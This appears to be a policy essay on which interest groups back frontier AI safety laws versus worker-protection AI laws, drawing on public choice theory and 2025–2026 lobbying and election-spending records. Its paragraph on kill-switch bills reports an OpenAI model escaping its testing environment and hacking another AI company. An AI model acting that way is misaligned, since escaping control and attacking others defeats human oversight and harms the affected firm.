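# Interest coalitions behind AI legislation, and whether job protection helps AI safety

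## The two kinds of AI law and the groups behind them

Legislation on artificial intelligence (AI) includes rules for the companies that build the most capable models and rules for the organizations that use AI. California has enacted both kinds. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for keeping their models from contributing to a catastrophe. SB 947, which he signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from firing or disciplining someone based on an AI system's output alone. The same two-year legislature passed both laws, but advocacy groups interested in AI safety sponsored SB 53, while unions sponsored SB 947. Unions, creative workers and licensed professions now press for AI rules in many legislatures, and it is unclear whether their pressure helps or hurts laws like SB 53.

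The two statutes bind very different parties. SB 53 applies in full to a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose model took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to explain in a plan how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it secures the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. The plan must cover the developer's internal use of the model as well as its release to customers.

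Under SB 947, an employer that relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker must have a person corroborate the decision with other information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews as examples of information that could be used. If the reviewer finds the system's output inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not act on it. These duties apply whether the software is a leading model or a crude scoring program. They begin on 1 July 2027, according to *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a briefing for employers by the law firm CDF Labor Law.

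The harms differ too. "Frontier" risk is danger that comes with the newest abilities of the most capable models, and "catastrophic" refers to the size of the damage. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Mass unemployment, the loss that worries unions most, falls outside this definition however many jobs disappear, because nobody could trace it to one incident that kills, injures or destroys property.

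*Frontier provisions* are legal duties aimed at large-scale harm from the most capable models. An *occupational protection* shields workers in a job from replacement, monitoring or discipline by AI, or keeps a human involved in a task. Examples include SB 947 and a 2026 California law against replacing state university faculty with AI. A *licensing rule* reserves a task or a title for licensed professionals. For instance, Oregon passed a bill that bars AI systems from using the title "nurse", as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*. Licensing rules sometimes restrict the professionals too. One of California's 2026 laws bars lawyers from handing core work such as drafting briefs to AI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

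The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, treats the two kinds of law differently. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and its drafters name SB 53 as a target. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the same clause would spare state rules on how businesses use AI. On a plain reading, Congress could override SB 53 and leave SB 947 in force.

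### Seven frontier provisions

Seven kinds of frontier provision recur in enacted laws and pending bills.

1. Published safety plan. Under SB 53 a large developer must write one, follow it, review it every year and justify any material change in public within 30 days.
2. Incident reporting. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. If lives are in imminent danger they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.
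3. Outside audit. Illinois requires one in its 2026 law, SB 315. SB 53 only asks large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments.
4. Whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects people who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, in the summary by the Governor of California (2025). This is labor law in form, and part of it sits in the state's Labor Code, but its purpose is to bring catastrophic risks to light.
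5. Testing or approval before release. SB 53 makes large developers summarize their own risk assessments when they launch a model, and no official has to approve the launch. In November 2026 Newsom released recommendations for mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, as Newsroom America reported in *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).
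6. Penalties or liability. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day.
7. Power to halt a release. Approval means that a model stays in the laboratory until somebody agrees to let it out. With a power to halt, a developer may release the model unless the government steps in, and some bills extend the power to models already in use.

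Lawmakers have accepted some of these far more readily than others. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine frameworks up to June 2026: six state bills, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a set of voluntary company commitments and a proposal from the developer Anthropic. All nine include a safety plan. Legislators in California and New York each put mandatory outside evaluation in a bill but removed it before the final version. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a "kill switch", a duty to be able to shut a model down, but none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined has one.

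The finding about kill switches soon became outdated. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company. Days later, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power, limited to 90 days at a time unless the Secretary makes a new finding of imminent risk. California's November recommendations also include emergency shutdown authority. All of these were still proposals in early December 2026. Because the seven provisions are at such different stages, a group's support for a bill that contains a safety plan is weak evidence of its view on audits or shutdown orders.

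### Who gains and who loses

The labels "industry" and "labor" are too coarse. A company that trains frontier models faces different rules from one that buys AI software to manage its warehouse, and nurses, screenwriters and electricians also face different rules from one another.

| Constituency | Stake in frontier provisions | Stake in occupational protections and licensing rules |
|---|---|---|
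| Frontier developers | Bear the duties and penalties; may gain if a rule matches their existing practice and binds rivals | Lose sales where customers must keep a person in the task |
| Investors and small AI firms | Mostly below the size thresholds; fear lower thresholds or duties that spread to them | Lose part of the market for labor-saving products |
| Business users of AI | Little direct cost | Pay for human review, notices and penalties |
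| Safety organizations | Their central aim | Little direct stake, though unions are possible allies |
| Office and service unions | Share the general public's interest in safety | Protect members from dismissal, monitoring and replacement |
| Creative workers and rights holders | Little direct stake; often want separate rules on consent and payment for training data | Writers and performers want protection from replacement, while studios may want the savings |
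| Licensed professions | Little direct stake | Keep control of tasks and titles |
| Building trades (construction unions) | May lose data-center work if strict rules slow investment | Little exposure to current rules |
| Consumer and civil-rights groups | Want companies to answer for dangerous products | Share unions' worry about biased or unexplained decisions |

Developers are less uniformly hostile than the table might suggest. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted frontier safety frameworks voluntarily, so a duty to publish one burdens them less than it would a newcomer. Anthropic even drafted a transparency framework for legislators to copy. CSIS interprets the industry's preference for light rules as a sign that companies want to make safety decisions themselves, which does not necessarily mean that they want less safety.

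The groups that sponsor a bill tend to be those with the most direct stake in it. In California, a sponsor is an outside organization that proposes a bill to a legislator and campaigns for it. The California Legislature (2025) lists three for SB 53: Economic Security California Action, an economic-policy group, and two AI policy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The state's labor federation and the Teamsters, a union best known for representing truck drivers, sponsored SB 947, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and possible penalties. More specialized unions sponsored narrower laws. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), a nurses' union sponsored the law that keeps licensed clinicians in charge of clinical decisions, and a faculty union sponsored the one that protects university teaching jobs.

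Two letters to Congress from 2026 show roughly how far the camps overlap. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, helped lead the first through its Tech Institute, and the text appears in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Its 42 signers include service and communications unions, the Writers Guild of America West, a voice actors' association and several civil-rights groups. They asked Congress to put workers' rights at the core of any federal AI law and to let states go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent the second letter to the Senate in September, with 20 organizations behind it. They called for binding government standards and independent audits, also with freedom for states to do more, but made no demand about jobs. ARI, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the consumer group Public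 Citizen signed both letters. No union signed the second, which could be because unions were indifferent or only because the organizers didn't ask them.

### Where a bill can change or die

A legislator in a US state introduces a bill, and one or more committees hear it, including a budget committee if it would cost the state money. The full chamber then votes, a stage known as "the floor", and the second chamber repeats the process. Committees can amend a bill or let it lapse, so lobbying concentrates there. In California, committee staff also publish analyses that list a bill's supporters and opponents, which is one reason so much of the evidence on AI coalitions comes from that state. Bills also face deadlines. In 2026, California bills had to pass their first chamber by 29 May (Marr, *Punching In*, 2026).

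A bill's text can change very late. An analysis from the California State Assembly describes amendments to SB 53 that limited the full safety plan requirement to large developers and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The governor can also veto a bill after it passes, as Newsom did in 2025 with an earlier version of SB 947. In New York, the governor can negotiate a bill's contents as well. Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, that state's frontier law, in December 2025 on condition that it be amended, and IAPP's *The new frontier* says the amendment brought the law into line with California's.

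A few people in Congress decide which bills advance. House leaders referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees, where LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending. A committee chair decides whether to hold a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it, and party leaders decide what reaches the floor. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, two senators with their own bipartisan AI bill, had to press those leaders for a vote in September 2026, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Most Senate bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, both chambers must pass identical text, and the president can veto it. Some of the bargaining happens before any text exists. Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models that September, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington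 block unsafe models* (2026) notes that one source for the terms was a lobbyist involved in the talks.

In the European Union, the European Commission, its executive, proposes a law. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each prepare amendments. Negotiators from the three institutions then settle a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and Council vote on the result. No president or governor can veto it. A group that loses in Parliament can still seek changes through a national government in the Council. Much of the detail comes later, in technical standards and codes of practice.

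### Four possible answers

Occupational interests could affect a frontier provision at any of these points. They *strengthen* it if they make the duty stricter, or make its enactment or survival more likely. They *dilute* it if they make the duty weaker, narrower or vaguer. Their own AI measures might *crowd out* the provision by taking the time, money or political credit it needed. Or they might have no effect, because the outcome would have been the same without them.

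One bill can crowd out another even when their supporters are not hostile to each other. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled an AI markup planned for the summer of 2026 and said he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. Labor had no visible part in that decision, but a worker-protection bill could displace a frontier bill in the same way. More than one of the answers can also be true at once. A union might help a safety plan through committee in one state while its other bills use up the governor's willingness to sign AI laws, and the building trades might oppose a measure that office workers support. Public choice, which studies politics by treating legislators, voters and lobbies as pursuing their own interests under rules, gives reasons to expect each of these outcomes under some conditions.

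Having no effect is the hardest of the four to detect, because the public record is full of endorsements, and a letter of support shows only which side a union took. Showing that the union influenced the outcome requires more evidence, such as an amendment that matches its demand, a legislator who changed position after it intervened, or a similar bill that failed where no union took part.

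## How one group's support can help or harm another group's cause

Public choice has a fairly well-developed account of when one group's support saves another group's bill, defeats it or makes no difference. Its main works date from 1962 to 1994 and cover topics such as rural roads, trucking and oil imports, but most of the reasoning also applies to AI.

### Why small groups out-organize large ones

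People who share an interest often fail to act on it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explained why without assuming that anyone is foolish or badly informed. Suppose a million people would each gain from a law. Each would benefit whether or not they campaigned for it, and one more contribution would hardly change the odds of passage. A self-interested person therefore contributes nothing, even if all million agree on the goal. In a small group, one member may stand to gain enough to justify paying for all the lobbying.

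Protection against an AI catastrophe is an extremely diffuse benefit. In an invented example, a law lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a thousand. That makes it worth $100 million a year, or about 29 cents for each of 340 million Americans. Another law saves 1,000 jobs that pay $80,000 a year. It is worth less in total, at most $80 million, but each of those workers has up to $80,000 at stake and knows it. Nobody will ever find out whether the safety law saved them, because no one can tell whom a prevented disaster would have harmed.

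Some large groups do organize, and Olson explained their lobbying as a by-product of something else they do. American unions gained lasting political power only after they turned to bargaining with employers, who could make membership a condition of the job. The American Medical Association offered doctors help against malpractice suits and a journal that 89 percent of Michigan doctors in one survey received. The professors' association had no comparable services to withhold from non-members, and Olson thought this was probably the main reason it never gained the doctors' influence.

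An industry with few firms does not need such inducements. In Olson's account, single industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole, which has the usual problems of a large group, failed to stop social-welfare legislation. By this reasoning, the few frontier developers should be formidable opponents of an audit requirement that would apply only to them.

Olson's theory fits safety organizations less well. Their supporters pay for a benefit that goes to everyone, and Olson wrote that his theory was not much use for studying philanthropic groups. Safety organizations usually lack a large membership to mobilize, which a union already has, along with staff and dues. Olson also noticed that people who join an organization for its services tend to stay even when they dislike its politics. Union leaders therefore have some room to support a frontier AI bill that few members asked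 for. Their support may be shallow, though, and I expect they would drop it before they dropped a job bill.

### What organized groups ask for, and when politicians agree

George Stigler wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. An industry or occupation may seek cash from the state, but it often does better with control over who can enter the business, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. It may also seek fixed prices or action against substitutes for what it sells. Stigler gives the example of the building trades, which used building codes to oppose labor-saving materials. A rule that keeps AI out of a nurse's or a lawyer's task has the same economic effect, whatever else it does for patients and clients.

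Stigler then looked at which occupations obtain licenses. A trade that serves the general public should meet little resistance, because each customer loses only a little, while a trade with a few well-organized customers should have more trouble. Veterinarians fitted this pattern, since states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed them later. In 1960, an average of about 40 percent of the members of ten licensed professions were employees, against nearly 90 percent in seven unlicensed ones. The evidence was thin, and Stigler admitted that the state-by-state results were not robust. Registered nurses were licensed although 91 percent of them were employees. If the argument is right, a rule reserving the title "nurse" should meet less opposition than a rule on dismissals, whose costs fall on employers with lobbyists.

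Sam Peltzman's 1976 model gives a larger role to losers who fight back. In it, a politician who wants the biggest possible majority grants favors to an industry until the next one would lose as many votes among consumers as it gains among producers, so nobody gets everything they asked for. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, place Stigler, Peltzman and Gary Becker in one tradition, in which outcomes reflect votes gained and lost at the margin. If that is right, passing a law normally requires diluting it somewhat.

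Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, also considered the waste that a policy causes. A subsidy or protective rule usually costs the losers more than it brings the winners, a difference economists call a deadweight cost. As it grows, the winners press less hard and the losers press harder. A human-review rule that costs employers little should thus survive more easily than one that makes a useful tool unusable. In Becker's model, groups also react to one another's pressure, which is harder to confirm. Ando, in *Do interest groups compete?*, examined lobbying over additions to the US endangered species list and found that groups responded to their own costs and benefits, but found no support for the idea that they responded to pressure from the other side. If AI lobbying works similarly, employers will oppose a bill because of its contents,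 and a union's support for it will not by itself provoke their opposition.

Grossman and Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994) models how political contributions affect trade policy. Each interest group tells a politician how much it will contribute for each policy the politician might choose. The politician then picks the policy with the highest weighted sum of contributions and general welfare. In a later summary, *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (2000), Grossman and Helpman report that the model fitted data on US trade protection, and that policymakers there appeared to put a high weight on general welfare, so contributions influenced policy but did not determine it.

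The same summary covers a model of endorsements in elections. When an issue only involves dividing a fixed sum, a group's endorsement has no effect, because voters outside the group infer that what benefits the group will leave them with less. When members and non-members can both gain, an endorsement can win votes, and candidates compete for it. If the same reasoning applies to bills, a union's endorsement should be more persuasive for a safety plan that benefits its members along with everyone else than for a rule that moves money from employers to its members.

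Groups can also trade support across separate measures, which is called logrolling. *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, imagines a township of 100 farmers in which four or five depend on each local road and all share the cost of repairs. If the farmers voted on each road separately, they would repair none, because about 95 of them would be paying for a road they never use. Once they promise each other votes, they repair every road, and spend more on each than makes sense even for the people living along it. A bargain needs only 51 votes, so its members ignore the share of the cost that falls on the other 49.

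Vote trading changes an outcome only when a minority cares more than the majority does. Broad but mild support for frontier AI safety is therefore fragile in a legislature, because allies of a few determined developers can trade their votes on other matters for votes against safety measures. Unions also have intense minorities behind them. A legislator close to labor might vote for a safety plan in return for a colleague's vote for protections against dismissal, and each measure would then help the other pass even if they were in separate bills.

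### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described an alliance that needs no such bargain. His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained a day without legal competition. A politician could please both groups while talking only about the Baptists' reasons. Yandle thought that industry and labor both want protection from technological change and from losses that threaten profits and jobs.

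Critics of AI regulation have applied the phrase to developers. Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* applies it to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who asked a Senate committee in May 2023 to regulate powerful AI systems. He suggested licenses for the most capable models, among other measures, and a license is the kind of entry barrier Stigler had in mind. The charge is plausible for licensing but weaker for SB 53, whose full duties fall only on the largest developers. Stigler noted that politics tends to favor small firms more than the market does. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. An exemption for small developers looks like the same kind of concession.

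Unions face a similar accusation. In *California's AI Fight Has National Implications*, an opinion piece in The American Spectator, Greenhut argues that California's unions use government to protect jobs and ignore the unintended consequences. The piece compares their AI campaign with Assembly Bill 5, a 2019 law that reclassified many contractors as employees. Unions are open about their interest in jobs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Unions Keep Pressure on Statehouses to Regulate AI, Protect Jobs*, organized labor can accept large language models and automated decisions as long as the law limits their use to replace, unfairly monitor or otherwise abuse workers. But that interest makes unions bootleggers only for laws like SB 947. They have no economic stake in SB 53, because a published safety plan doesn't protect anyone's job. A union that backs a frontier bill is acting more like a Baptist,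 or else expects a favor in return.

A self-interested supporter does not make a rule bad. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's later view that rules can be good for health or safety on balance and still restrict competition. Requiring proof that a new drug is safe and effective protects patients, but the cost of supplying that proof favors large drug companies. In Becker's model, the same competition for influence likewise produces both corrections of market failures and favors to the powerful. A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket gives Stigler's most quoted line as the prime example of overclaiming. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude".

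The theory is more useful as a reason to read a bill's text closely. A bootlegger's influence should show in the form of a rule, such as a license where a reporting duty would be enough, or a ban on software where human review would catch the same errors. Dudley, in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), drew on experience in several US administrations and found such alliances in all of them, but which moral arguments won depended heavily on who was in office. A union that borrows arguments about catastrophic risk may therefore gain much from them under one governor and little under the next.

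### A legislator's arithmetic

Grossman and Helpman's weighted sum can be reduced to a simple rule. A legislator backs a bill if

B + w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ > 0

B is the public benefit the legislator expects to get credit for. Each g is one group's gain, or its loss if negative, and each w is the weight the legislator gives that group because of its votes, money or expertise. In the table, developers have a weight of 3, and unions and employers each have a weight of 2. The entries for groups already include these weights, and all the numbers are invented.

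| Bill (invented numbers) | Public | Developers | Unions | Employers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier bill with audit | +10 | −12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Frontier bill without audit | +7 | −6 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Frontier bill with audit, endorsed by unions | +10 | −12 | +4 | 0 | +2 |
| Frontier bill with audit and costly job clause | +10 | −12 | +16 | −16 | −2 |
| Frontier bill without audit, with costly job clause | +7 | −6 | +16 | −16 | +1 |
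| Separate job bill, softened for employers | 0 | 0 | +12 | −8 | +4 |

A frontier bill that requires an outside audit fails on its own, at −2. If the sponsor removes the audit, the public benefit shrinks, but the developers' loss halves and the bill passes at +1. The developers have weakened the bill, and unions played no part.

Now suppose a union endorses the bill with the audit. Its members gain only 2 points, which the legislator could ignore until the union promised credit for the vote. With the weight of 2, their gain adds 4 points, raising the bill from −2 to +2, so it passes with the audit intact. However, a union that would support any version also raises the audit-free bill from +1 to +5, and a legislator who controls the text would prefer that one. To protect the audit, the union must be ready to withdraw its support if the audit is removed, so that the legislator compares +2 with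 +1. The endorsement would not change the outcome if developers had a weight of 5, because the bill with the audit would start at −10 and rise only to −6.

Suppose the sponsor then adds a clause that requires human review before a dismissal. Unions gain another 6 points, but employers, who had no reason to care about the frontier bill, lose 8. After weighting, the two groups cancel out and the bill is back at −2. Deleting the audit would save the bill, at +1, but safety groups would then lose the audit because of the job clause, whereas the endorsed bill would have kept it. The sponsor could instead delete the job clause, which would save the bill, at +2, only if the unions stay.

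Crowding out could happen if the job clause became a separate bill, its sponsor softened it until employers lost only 4 points, and the governor, using the same arithmetic, would sign only one AI bill this year. The job bill would score +4 and the endorsed frontier bill +2. The governor would sign either bill on its own, but would choose the job bill over the frontier bill. If the sponsors had instead put the softened clause into the frontier bill, the combined bill would have scored +6 and the governor would have signed both measures into law together.

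A job clause therefore helps a frontier bill if the unions' weighted gain from the clause exceeds the employers' weighted loss. The unions gain 12 in both versions, while the employers lose 8 in the softened version and 16 in the costly one, so only the softened clause helps. An incident such as the OpenAI model's escape in July 2026 might also raise the public benefit, B, so much that a frontier bill no longer needs allies.

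### What legislative records should show

Amendments are the most direct evidence. If unions strengthen frontier bills, the clauses they name in their letters should remain more often than similar clauses in bills without union support. Whistleblower protection will probably stay in, because it protects employees and unions know how to defend it. Audits are a harder test, because they cost developers more and no occupation depends on them. If legislators remove audits just as often from bills with strong union backing, the endorsements are not protecting that clause. A high passage rate for endorsed bills would be weaker evidence, because unions may prefer to endorse bills that were going to pass anyway.

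A clause can also weaken after the governor signs it, when an agency writes the detailed rules. In Groll and O'Halloran's model, if the legislature's limits do not bind, the final strictness of a rule is

x = x_A − β/(2α)

where x_A is the strictness the agency wants, β is the burden that industry lobbying puts on the agency, and α is the cost of lobbying to the industry. With invented values of 10 for x_A, 4 for β and 1 for α, the result is 8. If β rises to 20, the agency proposes no regulation at all and the industry never has to lobby. A quiet docket is therefore poor evidence that developers had no influence, and a union that leaves the coalition on signing day may lose what it helped to win.

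Committee analyses list a bill's supporters and opponents, so they should show whether job clauses bring new opponents. Tullock observed in *Achieving Deregulation* that people whom a reform would hurt oppose it strongly unless somebody compensates them. Employers' associations should therefore join the opposition list when a job clause is added and leave it if the clause is removed. If they already opposed the frontier-only version, the clause did not create their opposition, though their letters might show that it gave them another reason. The lists also show whether unions still support the bill after losing the clause they wanted, which is the best sign of how much they care about the rest of it.

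If job bills crowd out frontier bills, a governor who signs a job bill should be less likely to sign a frontier bill in the same session. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier bill, and vetoed the earlier version of SB 947, a job bill. This could reflect a limited willingness to sign AI laws, but it was the job bill that lost, and one pair of decisions can have many other explanations. Stronger evidence would be a frontier bill that stalled while leaders or the governor gave its place to a job bill. Evidence against crowding out would be a session in which both kinds pass at full strength, or a frontier bill that dies when no job bill is competing with it.

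## What lobbying and campaign records show

Legislators wrote disclosure laws to show the public who pays to influence officials. The filings weren't designed to show who added a provision to a bill or kept opponents from removing it, which is what we would need to know to judge unions' role in frontier AI provisions. They are still useful to readers who know what each type of filing leaves out.

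### What the filings contain

| Record | What filers or officials disclose | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| US federal lobbying reports | Total spending each quarter, lobbyists' names, subjects, bills, and the chambers or agencies they contacted | The filer's position, the clause in dispute, spending on each bill |
| California and New York lobbying reports | Payments, and the bills or agencies lobbied | The clause in dispute, spending on each bill |
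| Committee analyses | Supporters and opponents of a bill at one hearing | How hard each group worked, later changes of mind |
| EU Transparency Register | Yearly lobbying costs, often as a range, and the laws of interest | Spending on each law |
| EU meeting logs | Date, participants, a short subject line | What anyone asked for, and most contacts with national governments |
| US election-spending reports | Donors, amounts, the candidate a group supports or opposes | What policy the donor wants, and who gave to a nonprofit donor |
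| Annual reports of US unions and nonprofits | Overall budgets, with totals for political work or lobbying | Any division by issue |

Reports filed under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act don't show which side of a bill a group took. A developer lobbying to strip the audit requirement from a bill and a union lobbying to keep it would both list the same bill under the same subject. The Act also covers only contact with officials and the work that goes into it, so the reports mostly leave out advertising, grants to think tanks, and campaigns that get members to phone their senators. Because unions are especially well placed to run phone campaigns, the reports probably understate unions' efforts more than companies'.

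Committee analyses record groups' positions on a bill, which makes them the best routine source on coalitions. But they give one line each to a federation with two million members and a nonprofit with three employees. Each position also applies to a particular version of the bill. A union that in April endorsed a bill requiring an audit may still be listed as a supporter in August, after the requirement was removed, either because it accepted the change or because it didn't send a new letter.

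### Federal lobbying money

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Specialist AI developers spend less, but their lobbying budgets have grown faster. The table's 2025 figures come from two Axios articles, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from Issue One, a group that campaigns for limits on money in politics.

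| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Latest company figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.9 million (third quarter) |
| Google (Alphabet) | $3.6 million | $5.3 million (second quarter) |
| Microsoft | $2 million | about $3 million (second quarter) |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.25 million (second quarter) |
| Anthropic | $1 million | $1.97 million (second quarter) |
| OpenAI | $920,000 | $1.2 million (second quarter) |

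Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It spent about $3.6 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and usually opposes regulating them, spent $790,000 in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios (2025), and $1.3 million in the third.

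These totals vary with who compiles them. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news arm of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The difference may come from double counting, because a company's own total should already include its payments to outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same payments as income. Either series can show a trend, but comparing a quarter from one with a quarter from the other would be misleading.

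Not all of this money is spent on AI policy, let alone frontier safety. Amazon, Google and Meta also lobby on taxes, trade and online privacy. The specialists lobby on fewer issues, but safety is only one of them. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz's filing from mid-2025 covered digital assets and anti-money-laundering proposals.

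Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Lobbying filings don't divide their totals by subject, so any such figure depends on the analyst's rule for assigning money to AI. Counting organizations avoids this problem, but it gives a company that lobbies on AI only occasionally the same weight as one that runs a full campaign. OpenSecrets, which compiles lobbying data, counted 648 companies lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before.

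Comparable figures for labor and the professions are harder to compile. The AFL-CIO, the nurses' unions and the American Medical Association all file federal lobbying reports, but their totals include spending on wages, pensions, hospital payments and other issues. The creative sector offers a rough comparison: the recording industry spent $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2025, about twice Anthropic's $910,000. That spending represents record companies more than musicians, and it also covers issues other than AI. Counting the frontier AI bills each organization lists in its reports would be a better comparison than spending, since a union that never lists such a bill is unlikely to have lobbied on one in Washington.

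Lobbying filings do not support the claim, made by the head of a safety nonprofit quoted by POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Anthropic asks Congress for new rules and outspends OpenAI on lobbying. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes federal efforts to freeze state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards. That gift was more than five times what Anthropic spent on its own federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Gifts like this make a safety organization's budget a poor measure of independent support for safety. Public First Action does not publish its donors, and the gift is public only because Anthropic announced it. Most nonprofits' budgets eventually appear in public tax returns, but usually long after the legislative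 session the money was meant to influence.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Election reports show which side a donor took, at least between candidates. Donors mainly give through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with the candidates they help. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats this election cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

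Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its largest donors. Public First, which has Anthropic's support, wants stronger safeguards. Both networks support Republicans and Democrats, and both accept some safeguards. They differ most over whether federal law should override state laws.

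Figures for Leading the Future's size also vary by source. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the network's April announcement that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Michigan Public's figure in June was more than $75 million. The larger number may include pledges as well as affiliates' money. Brockman later withdrew $25 million under pressure from tech workers, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). The network ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

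On the other side, Anthropic had given Public First Action a total of $40 million by September, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go toward elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Such a gift can still help a campaign indirectly, because it pays for other work and frees unrestricted donations for campaigning.

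Meta concentrated on state elections. It set aside $65 million in 2026 to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to a New York Times figure cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. A Meta-backed committee spent $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Spending on state elections bears more directly on frontier provisions than most of the congressional spending does, because states, unlike Congress, have enacted such provisions. It is also harder to track because each state has its own disclosure rules.

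Labor's part in AI-specific election spending was small. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded by tech employees, unions and parents, started in June with about $5 million and a goal of raising $15 million, as Constantin reported in *Guardrails Alliance* (2026). It is unclear how much of the $5 million came from unions. Unions also campaign for candidates in their own names on a much larger scale, but they do so for reasons such as wages, health care and labor law, so any estimate of the share related to AI would be guesswork.

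Guardrails did have a clear condition. Its sister organization, Guardrails Action, wrote to candidates in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). A union that wants to keep an audit requirement in a bill has to attach the same kind of condition to its support.

### What the election results can and cannot tell

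| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
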